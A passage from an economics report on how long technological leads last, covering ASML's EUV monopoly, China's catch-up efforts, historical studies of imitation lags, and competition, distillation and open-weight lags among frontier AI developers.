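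F has also probably risen above $10 billion. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, although this covered all its products. An entrant would have to match machines that improve every year, so the cost of entry would keep rising, as Sutton described.

The formula also leaves out how few buyers there are. *Lithography systems*, from heise online, lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as the chipmakers that place the orders. A newcomer that failed to win over two or three of them would have hardly any market, but these companies could also finance a second supplier if they wanted one badly enough.

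### Know-how and suppliers

Much of what ASML and its suppliers know is tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. The best evidence that it matters comes from a secret Chinese project described in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). In early 2025, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine. Two people familiar with the project said copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

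The law gave ASML little protection against losing such knowledge. In 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

The Shenzhen team had experienced staff, but its machine lagged far behind ASML's, mainly because the team could not obtain optics like those from Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make. Zeiss supplies all the optics for ASML's EUV machines, and the two companies worked together on EUV for two decades before the first products appeared. Suppliers have also constrained ASML, which named their capacity as its biggest difficulty when it wanted to raise output from 40 machines a year to about 60 in 2022.

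The Shenzhen project had state funding and could ignore ASML's patents, yet by December 2025 it had not produced a working chip. This suggests that know-how and access to suppliers are stronger barriers than patents or money. But export controls prevented the team from buying the parts it needed, and suppliers might be more willing to sell to a Japanese or American entrant.

### Export controls and the Chinese market

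The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV machine there. Later controls also covered some DUV machines. ASML still sells other DUV models in China, and the country accounted for 23% of its system sales in the third quarter of 2026.

These controls protect a Chinese manufacturer of EUV machines from competing with ASML at home. Chinese chipmakers cannot import ASML's EUV machines, so they would have reason to buy even a slow, unreliable domestic one. In an open market, the manufacturer would have to persuade them to choose an untested machine over ASML's. The Chinese government also wants independence from foreign suppliers as a goal in itself, so it may pay for development that a private investor would reject.

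In November 2026, US lawmakers were considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their export controls or face American ones, including on ASML's immersion DUV machines. Bakolia (2026), in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, reports that the Dutch trade minister planned to ask Washington not to enforce the act if it passed. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned that it would speed up China's development of rival machines. His company would lose sales under the act, but the economic argument is sound because Chinese chipmakers that can buy ASML's DUV machines have less reason to pay for inferior local ones.

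### How far China has got

China has built parts of an EUV machine and at least one prototype, but there is no reliable evidence that it has a machine ready for volume production. The prototype in Shenzhen generates EUV light. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The table compares these dates with ASML's.

| Stage | ASML | Shenzhen project |
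|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 2006 | 2025 |
| First chips from a prototype | 2008 | 2028 (official target) or 2030 |
| First production machine | 2013 | No date reported |
| First products on sale | 2019 | No date reported |

The catch-up lag is 19 years for the prototype and would be 20 to 22 years for the first chips. ASML took eleven years to get from test chips to products on sale. China could be faster, because its engineers know that the method works and have parts from older ASML machines to study.

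Another Chinese company, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its power as 15 watts, or 6% of the 250 watts that ASML needed. If output were proportional to power, 15 watts would produce seven or eight wafers an hour. The company claims that 90% of the components are Chinese. In 聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*, its staff said that domestic versions of the remaining components were less stable than imports, and that mass production was three to five years away.

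Outside experts are more doubtful. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports scepticism that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States that export controls are futile. He says China announced an older type of lithography machine years ago, but he has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

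China has made more progress with DUV. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun production and planned to make about five machines that year and twenty in 2027. ASML sold 45 immersion DUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the Chinese model was still far from matching ASML's.

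The Chinese electronics company Huawei is trying to make advanced chips without EUV. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), it is shortening the connections inside its chips and packing their components more tightly. Its own target is to reach the density of a "1.4-nanometre" chip by 2031. This would be a form of inventing around EUV.

### What ASML can decide

Being the sole supplier has been profitable for ASML. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 52.8% in 2025 and 57.5% in the third quarter of 2026. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, the company attributed the 39% growth in EUV sales in 2025 to significantly higher prices as well as more machines. The most a chipmaker will pay for an EUV machine depends partly on the cost of using repeated DUV exposures instead, but ASML also dominates the market for DUV machines.

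ASML also has some influence over which chipmakers can expand. It expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028, so a chipmaker's expansion depends partly on its place in the queue. A shortage of machines eventually limits the supply of chips to AI developers.

ASML does not control what its customers build or when they switch to its newest machine. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design many of the most advanced chips, and TSMC and others manufacture them. Intel plans to use the newest machine, called High-NA, in production in 2028, and so does Samsung for memory chips, while TSMC intends to wait until 2030 or 2031.

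ASML also does not have the final say over who may buy an EUV machine. Governments blocked sales to China, which was easier with one manufacturer to regulate than it would have been if several countries had made the machines.

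## How long imitation took across many technologies

People remember the steam engine, the telephone and ASML's machines because they were important or because somebody fought over them, so their owners may have kept rivals out for longer or shorter than usual. Several economists have measured how long imitation took across dozens of less famous products, although they did not all measure the same interval.

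### From first sale to first competitors

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major new products in the United States. They counted the years from each product's commercial introduction until later competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. At a steady rate of decline, the interval would have halved about every 23 years.

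They attribute the change mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage. Growing markets also helped, as the simple model of entry would predict. Patents are a poor explanation, because the seventeen-year term was too short to keep rivals away for 33 years and did not shorten while the interval did.

The study probably overstates the decline. If a product introduced in 1980 had no competitor for 33 years, its first would have appeared in 2013, twelve years after the study came out. The average for recent products could therefore include only fairly short intervals, unlike the average for the oldest products. Forty-six products spread over a century also leave only a handful for each period, so one or two slow cases can change an average a lot. The direction of the trend is more believable than the exact figures. *First-mover/pioneer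 strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012), a review of research on early entry, cites a separate study from 2003 that also found followers entering faster in newer product categories.

It can also be hard to say when competition began. Bell's lead in the telephone was either less than two years or about seventeen, depending on whether Western Union's brief entry counts. How the product is defined matters too. One well-known study treated Xerox as a latecomer to the copier market, while Lieberman and Montgomery regard it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers.

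### The cost and time of copying

In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study of imitation costs, and Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises the results. They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. For each product, they compared the innovator's spending with what a legal imitator would have to spend on research, prototypes, plant, equipment and starting up production and sales. If the product was patented, the imitator's cost included inventing around the patent.

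On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. But for half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the innovation. For about one product in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that no patent disclosed.

Patents usually made little difference to these costs. The firms estimated that a patent had raised the cost of imitating a typical patented product by 11%, with figures of about 30% for prescription drugs, 10% for chemicals and 7% for electronics and machinery. In the simple model of entry, a second firm that must pay $6 million to enter needs a market worth $24 million. If a patent adds 11% to the cost of entry, the market must be worth about $27 million, a size that a growing market would soon reach.

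Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms thought about half of the patents had delayed the first imitator by a few months at most, and about 15% by four years or more. Patenting would have made two unpatented products easier to copy, because their makers would have had to disclose what they were keeping secret.

Fourteen of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so for those the researchers relied on the innovator's own estimate of what copying would take. All the firms were major companies in the north-eastern United States, and the products were recent. The researchers measured the imitator's time from the start of its own research, so the figures do not show how far behind the innovator it finished, which also depends on when it started.

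### How soon rivals found out

How soon an imitator can start depends on how soon it learns what the innovator is doing. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield estimated that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. It generally took them no more than about a year to learn in detail how the product or process worked.

Suppose an innovator needs five years to bring a product to market and decides after one year of research to develop it. An imitator needs 70% as long, or three and a half years.

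- If the imitator hears about the decision 18 months later and starts at once, it finishes after six years, one year behind the innovator.
- If it waits until the product goes on sale, it finishes after eight and a half years, three and a half years behind.

The one-year lag is close to the shortest an imitator could expect, because a firm that knows only about a rival's decision has no product to take apart.

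Lieberman and Montgomery list the usual ways that a firm's knowledge spreads, including employees changing jobs, published research, conversations with customers, factory tours and rivals taking products apart. They add that knowledge of manufacturing processes tends to spread more slowly than knowledge of products.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* tracked ideas through citations instead of asking managers. It found that the most common delay before one firm's work reached another was 3.3 years for scientific results and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are longer than the ones Mansfield found, partly because a firm may use an idea well before it publishes anything that cites the source.

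Even well-informed rivals can fail, as Nikon and Canon did with EUV lithography. But probably few of the products in Mansfield's averages needed suppliers as specialised as Zeiss.

### What firms rely on

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research executives in more than 100 manufacturing industries how well different methods protected innovations. The executives generally considered patents less effective than lead time (the head start over competitors) and the experience a firm gains by producing first.

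Executives rated secrecy above patents for protecting new processes, but below patents for protecting new products. Some patents also gave little protection because it was hard to prove that they were valid or had been infringed.

Drug companies depended on patents, while makers of semiconductors and computers gave them low ratings. Mansfield found a similar pattern when he asked another sample of 100 firms in twelve industries which of their inventions had needed a patent. Drug and chemical companies said they would not have developed or introduced 30% or more of their inventions without one. The figure was about 10% to 20% in petroleum, machinery and metal products. In office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber and textiles, every firm said patents had not been essential to any invention between 1981 and 1983.

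Even so, carmakers patented about 60% of their patentable inventions. A patent can be worth its modest cost even to a firm that would have made the invention without it.

These ratings are executives' opinions, mostly about ordinary innovations. An industry that rates patents low on average can still have a few very strong ones, like the 15% in Mansfield's study that held imitators off for four years or more. Bell's telephone patent would have been an exception in almost any survey.

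Firms may have valued a head start so highly, even if rivals caught up within a few years, because they can keep the customers and brand they gain in that time, as they can after a patent expires. A 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which Lieberman and Montgomery describe, found that pioneers earned more than their followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. If that is typical, the extra profit lasted much longer than the period without competitors.

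Entering early does not help a firm if the complementary assets are missing. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of chip lithography by Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, who found that toolmakers did not benefit from being first into a new generation when other companies' masks and light-sensitive chemicals were not ready for it.

### Using a technology without being able to make it

Some much longer lags come from research on adoption, meaning when people began to use a technology. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. The main weakness is that Comin and Hobijn estimated many of the starting dates from the shape of each country's later growth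 in use, much as fitted curves were used to estimate unobserved dates for steam engines.

A country's adoption lag can be very different from a rival producer's catch-up lag, because a country can adopt a technology by buying it. Taiwan and South Korea adopted EUV machines after a short lag, but no producer in either country has caught up with ASML, which makes them. France bought its first Watt engine two years before the Périer brothers built a copy.

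A firm can also take its technology abroad and keep control of it by transferring it to its own subsidiaries. Mansfield reports that in the 1960s about 27% of the technologies that US multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries were less than five years old. In 1969–78 the share was about 75%, so the host countries were getting newer technology.

Users can also be slow to adopt a technology that many firms produce, so a long adoption lag does not show that an owner was keeping anyone out. Factories could choose between competing makers of electric motors for decades before most of them switched. In a sample of important new techniques in coal mining, steel, railways and brewing, Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years after the first commercial use for all the major American firms in the industry to begin using them. Profitable techniques spread faster,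 and those that needed a large investment spread more slowly.

### Races between governments

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six arms races between the United States and the Soviet Union and concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. However, patents play no part in an arms race, and governments can spend far more than most firms.

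Most of his intervals match the known dates, but three of them depend on what counts as reaching the goal.

| Capability | Leader and follower | Bostrom's lag | How it compares with the known dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US 1945, USSR 1949 | 49 months | Matches the first tests |
| Fusion bomb | US 1952, USSR 1953 | 36 months | Matches the Soviet two-stage bomb of November 1955; the simpler device of 1953 came after 9 months |
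| Satellite | USSR 1957, US 1958 | 4 months | Matches the first launches |
| Human spaceflight | USSR 1961, US 1961 | 1 month | The first American flight did not reach orbit; an American orbited the Earth 10 months after the first Soviet cosmonaut |
| Intercontinental missile | US 1959, USSR 1960 | 4 months | Matches entry into service; the Soviet Union had made the first long-range test flight, in August 1957 |
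| Missile with separately aimed warheads | US 1970, USSR 1975 | 60 months | Matches deployment |

The missile race even has a different winner if it is measured from the first flight. But none of these corrections would change Bostrom's general conclusion. The median of his six lags is 20 months, and it rises to about two years if only orbital flights count as human spaceflight.

Bostrom mentions that espionage, published information and the knowledge that the technology was possible made it easier for the follower to catch up. Fear of falling behind also made governments willing to spend almost any amount. A company that wants to copy a competitor's product rarely has all of these advantages.

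How long the first rival took is also a poor guide to how long others took. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States, Britain after seven years, France after 15, China after 19, India after 29, Pakistan after 53 and North Korea after 61. The United States lost its monopoly quickly, but for decades only a handful of states had the weapon. Some of the delay came from treaties and outside pressure, and many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to.

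China's EUV prototype, which came 19 years after ASML's, looks more like these later cases than like the Soviet bomb.

### What each study timed

The results range from months to decades largely because the researchers started and stopped the clock at different points.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Gort | Product goes on sale | Competitors begin to enter | Almost 33 years around 1900; 3.4 years for 1967–86 |
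| Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner | Imitator begins its research | Imitator's product goes on sale | About 70% of the innovator's time |
| Mansfield (1985) | Firm decides to develop a product or process | Rivals know about the decision | 12 to 18 months |
| Mansfield, on users | First commercial use | All major firms in the industry have begun to use it | Generally over 10 years |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention | A country begins to use it | 45 years on average |
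| Bostrom | First state succeeds | Nearest rival state succeeds | 1 to 60 months |

The intervals from Agarwal and Gort and from Bostrom come closest to measuring how long competitors take to catch up with the leader. Agarwal and Gort's may be too short, because a competitor can enter with a worse product and need several more years to match the leader.

### Failed imitators and kept secrets

The time an imitation took can be measured only if someone succeeded, so a technology that every imitator failed to copy may drop out of a study's sample. The Soviet Union tried to land people on the Moon and gave up after the United States had done it. Bostrom's table does not include that race and could not have given a lag for it. A list of completed imitations would leave out EUV lithography for the same reason. Mansfield and his colleagues did better than most by keeping the 14 products that had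 no imitator, 29% of their sample, though they had to estimate the missing figures.

Historical sources also omit failed pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery warn that the available data may go back only to the first firm that succeeded. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis looked for earlier entrants in 36 product categories and found that 47% of the pioneers had failed. If a study mistakes a later entrant for the pioneer, it measures the time to imitation from too late a date, and the apparent leader may itself be an imitator.

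Secrecy can hide the work of either a leader or a follower, which distorts the record of how long imitation took. University researchers published two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s, but this became public only much later. Until then, the university researchers appeared to have been first, although they had independently reached the same ideas a few years after the British. When a follower hides its work, the leader's advantage looks longer than it was, and some of the unlicensed copies of Watt's engine left no trace.

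The best-known secrets lasted far longer than anything in the modern studies. Bostrom notes that China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, partly by making it a capital crime to reveal the method. Europeans learned to make porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after the Chinese. Both secrets date from a time when knowledge spread slowly, and they are on record because they eventually got out.

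The studies are good evidence that, by the late twentieth century, competitors matched most ordinary products within a few years. They are much weaker evidence about how often an owner keeps everyone out for decades, because a technology that nobody has copied has no imitation date to average.

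## How long leads last in AI, and what protects them

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it led all other language models for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. This ranking comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score per model. From February 2024 until June 2026, seventeen models held first place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

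### Seven weeks for a model, longer for a firm

The seven-week figure makes competition look faster than it was, because it counts models rather than firms, and OpenAI often replaced its own leading model. Its o1 replaced o1-mini in first place in December 2024, and GPT-5 replaced o3-pro the following August. OpenAI then held first place on Epoch's scores until at least June 2026, except for about three weeks in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

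A better measure of the catch-up lag is how long another firm took to pass each of OpenAI's leading models. The table shows these times, calculated from the same scores.

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival model to pass it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
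| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | None by late June; Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) came within 0.3 points after 47 days | – |

Since GPT-4, rivals have needed about two to three and a half months to catch up with OpenAI's best models, and by then OpenAI often had a newer one. On the day Claude Opus 4.6 passed GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI released a model that scored 0.3 points higher than Opus. When Claude Opus 4.8 passed GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 Pro for five weeks.

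Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since each score has a margin of error of several points. Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and says a stricter rule would make several leads moderately longer.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters (the "weights"). The companies competing for first place keep their weights private, so they can refuse a customer. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that power. The model's safeguards are also easy to bypass because nobody controls access, as The Decoder points out.

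From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measured the gap for each day by counting back to the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, released its open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.4. Closed models had first passed that score 153 days earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. No better open model had appeared by 28 May, so the lag had grown to 191 days.

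That is more than six months. Epoch's headline average is lower, at four months, because an open model can count as having caught up before it has the higher score. Epoch randomly redraws the benchmark results many times, recalculates the scores, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the draws. If Epoch instead requires the open model to have the higher score, as in the Kimi example, the average lag rises to six months.

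A third calculation gives a slightly longer lag, about seven months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another index and measured the lag only on each model's release date. By that method, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 3.4 months after that model's release. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scored below both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which was then seven months old.

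The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that in the institute's own tests of hacking skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* has newer results for cyber tasks and for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

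| What the test measured | Period or date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| General capability (Epoch) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
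| Cyber tasks (Epoch) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's general lag grew slightly while AISI's cyber lag shrank, and the two organisations use different cyber tests. But all the lags are under a year, whereas competitors took 3.4 years on average to enter the market for new American products in 1967–86.

### What the measured lags miss

Benchmarks can only compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results to score a model, and it warns that leading companies do not always release their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), selected partners had been using the model to find and fix bugs before the public could use it. If a company holds back a model for six months, its true lead may be six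 months longer than the published scores suggest.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch reports that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and considers such tuning a plausible reason. One comparison of public and private tests suggested that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. But part of the difference may arise because some of the companies that run open models for testers run them badly.

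Older comparisons of open and closed models also gave conflicting results. Azoulay and colleagues describe a test on exam questions for kidney specialists in which open models did much worse than GPT-4 and Claude 2, even though some public rankings had shown open models catching up.

An average score is also a poor measure of reliability. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 95%. On a single question they look almost equal. On a task with twenty steps, where any mistake ruins the result, the first succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and the second only 36% (0.95²⁰). A customer who wants a model to work unsupervised might pay a lot for that difference.

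A model that is several months behind can still be very capable. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Patents on AI methods

Google has a patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, but rivals use transformers too. A transformer lets a model weigh each word in a passage against the others when it interprets or predicts text. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and the company received a US patent two years later.

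The patent covers a design with an encoder, which reads an input such as a French sentence, and a decoder, which produces an output such as the English translation. OpenAI's GPT models have only a decoder, so they appear to fall outside the patent. Rivals got around Edison's lamp patent in the same way.

Google could hardly have claimed much more. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because someone runs it on a computer, a limit that goes back to *O'Reilly v. Morse*. A broad claim to predicting the next word with a neural network would also have come too late, because researchers had done that by 2000. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from training larger models on more data with more chips, which a company cannot patent.

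Patents also arrive slowly. Google waited about two years for this one, long enough for fifteen changes of leader at the recent pace.

Azoulay and colleagues compare AI patents to lottery tickets, which may be worth buying even though most will turn out to be worthless. A few could prove valuable, because the transformer patent has years left to run and companies have patented many narrower techniques. But no developer has yet used a patent to force a rival out of the market for large language models. The biggest companies all have patents, so a firm that sued one of them could expect a countersuit. The same threat pushed General Electric and Westinghouse into sharing their patents in 1896.

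### Secrecy, staff and distillation

Developers rely much more on secrecy. They can let millions of people use a model without revealing its weights, training data or training methods. Training also takes a lot of tacit knowledge, such as how to fix a training run that is going wrong. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this gave the pioneers fairly strong protection, but they expected it to weaken as skilled staff became less scarce and moved between companies.

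The main example of secrecy failing is Meta's Llama model. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a copy on the forum 4chan. Within a month, developers at universities and small companies had produced a series of improved versions. By the end of the year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were descended from Llama. In a leaked memo, a Google employee warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". Customers still flocked to ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million weekly users by November 2023.

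Companies also deliberately published details of how they trained their models. Meta released the logbooks from training an earlier model, including its engineers' day-to-day problems. In early 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described how it had trained R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open model of this kind. It came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first prominent model of this kind, whereas open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on the same test.

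People carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and three years later its model ended GPT-4's lead. The eight Google researchers who wrote the transformer paper all eventually left, and several founded AI companies. Many leading developers are in California, whose courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can sue a former employee for taking documents but can do little to stop them from using what they remember.

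Distillation requires only access to a rival's product, not leaked information or former employees. A developer sends the rival's model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In an early demonstration in 2023, Stanford researchers created Alpaca by training the smallest Llama model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. Alpaca imitated the style of OpenAI's model well but did not match its abilities.

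Companies have since alleged distillation on a much larger scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These claims come from the accusers themselves, and they do not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying.

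Developers have tried to prevent distillation. Their terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, because an imitator can learn more from a step-by-step solution than from an answer alone. It also asks some business customers for proof of identity. Anthropic looks for patterns of use that suggest systematic copying and shares what it finds with other companies. These measures can't stop distillation completely, because customers have to be able to see the answers they buy.

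Distillation has limits for the imitator too. It can start only once the imitator has access to the other model, so it is a poor way to take the lead. It may also transfer some skills better than others. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on turning 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. The tests alone cannot confirm this, but it is plausible, because developers try to stop their models from answering dangerous questions, which would leave an imitator few good answers to copy.

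### The prediction in *Old Moats for New Models*

Azoulay and colleagues predicted that patents and secrecy would not keep new firms out for long, but that a few large companies would still dominate because they would control six complementary assets: computing power for training, the capacity to serve users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data, and the improvements that come from having many users. They expected newcomers to build applications on top of the leaders' models and to depend on those leaders much as app developers depend on Apple and Google.

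Computing power is the most obvious barrier. In early 2024, Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, which would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices. Training is only part of the cost. By one informal estimate cited in the essay, running ChatGPT cost more each week than training GPT-4 had cost in total. A company that copies a model perfectly still needs data centres to sell it on that scale.

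But computing power is partly what Teece would call a generic asset, since a developer with enough money can rent it. Anthropic trains its models on computers owned by Amazon and by Google, a competitor. Computing power also does not guarantee a lead. Epoch estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher. Both estimates of computation are speculative, but the difference is large.

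Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that high training costs do not protect the leaders, because a rival can match a model cheaply if it waits about six months. Their first reason is that researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation. Their second is that performance follows a power law, so each further gain takes a much larger increase in computation. For example, if a model's errors are proportional to its computation raised to the power −0.05, a rival with a tenth of the computation would make only about 12% more errors (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12).

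Epoch's figures give some support to this. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026, almost matching GPT-5's score from eight and a half months earlier, and Epoch estimates that it took about 15% as much computation to train. In the simple entry formula, √(S/F), cutting the cost of entry to 15% of its old level makes room for about 2.6 times as many firms, but the market for a model that is eight months out of date is also smaller. The estimates leave out the cost of failed experiments, staff and data centres, so the true cost of entry may have fallen by less. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $294,000 for training R1 is misleading because it covers only the last stage of training, not the much more expensive model that R1 was built on.

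Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having many users improves a model enough to protect its owner. Until late 2024, developers mostly improved their models by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers can build such environments without any users, which weakens one of the six assets on the list. But a company can still learn from users' behaviour which tasks matter to them and where its model fails.

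Distribution and customer relationships are harder to buy. Google can put its model in its search engine and Chrome browser, and Meta can put one in WhatsApp. Once a business has connected a model to its records and trained its staff to use it, switching to a slightly better one may not be worth the trouble.

### Entry, prices and market shares since the prediction

New firms entered, and many built their own models instead of applications. xAI started in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 scored the same as OpenAI's o3, which was then three months old. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai released models no more than about a year behind the leaders'. Politics helped these three Chinese companies somewhat, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell in their large home market.

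Firms found it harder to stay near the front than to reach it. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 in April 2026, still below GPT-5's score from the previous August. Anthropic made four of the six models in the table of rivals that passed or nearly matched OpenAI, and Google made the other two. Goldstein and Salib likewise count only about three companies at the frontier. The market is therefore concentrated, as predicted, for the best models but not for models a few months older.

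Azoulay and colleagues thought a single "rogue" technology giant might keep the market open by publishing its models. They had Meta in mind, but doubted it would keep doing so. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, its leading model in April 2026, and the strongest open-weight models that spring came from several Chinese companies.

Prices fell quickly. OpenAI charged $30 to process a million tokens (words or parts of words) of input with GPT-4 in 2023, and $1.25 with the much better GPT-5 in August 2025. Customers did not save the whole difference, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Better chips and methods explain some of the fall, and competition probably explains a good part of the rest. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, and a developer cannot charge much more than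 such a rival for long unless its model is better or easier to use. Epoch also found that models small enough to run on a home computer reached the level of the best models within a year.

Cheap alternatives did not win most of the market. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 how businesses divided their spending on access to language models:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
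| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| The three together | 69% | 88% |

Menlo's estimates call for some caution because the firm has invested in Anthropic and based them partly on a survey. They also measure spending, which understates the use of open models because those are cheap or free. The estimates suggest that the market became more concentrated, as Azoulay and colleagues had predicted, while the largest supplier lost almost half its share in two years.

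Consumers were more loyal than businesses. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, eight times as many as two years earlier, even though rivals' models had repeatedly overtaken its own over that period. A business that buys access to a model through software can often send the same request to another supplier, and many businesses use several. Most consumers have no similar way to compare models, and they may be used to ChatGPT and have past conversations saved there.

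## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent

In March 2026 the best models from four companies were within 25 points of one another on a rating system borrowed from chess, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). With a gap that small, people comparing two answers would prefer the top model to the fourth at most 54% of the time. Such a small lead can last only if something stops rivals from closing it.

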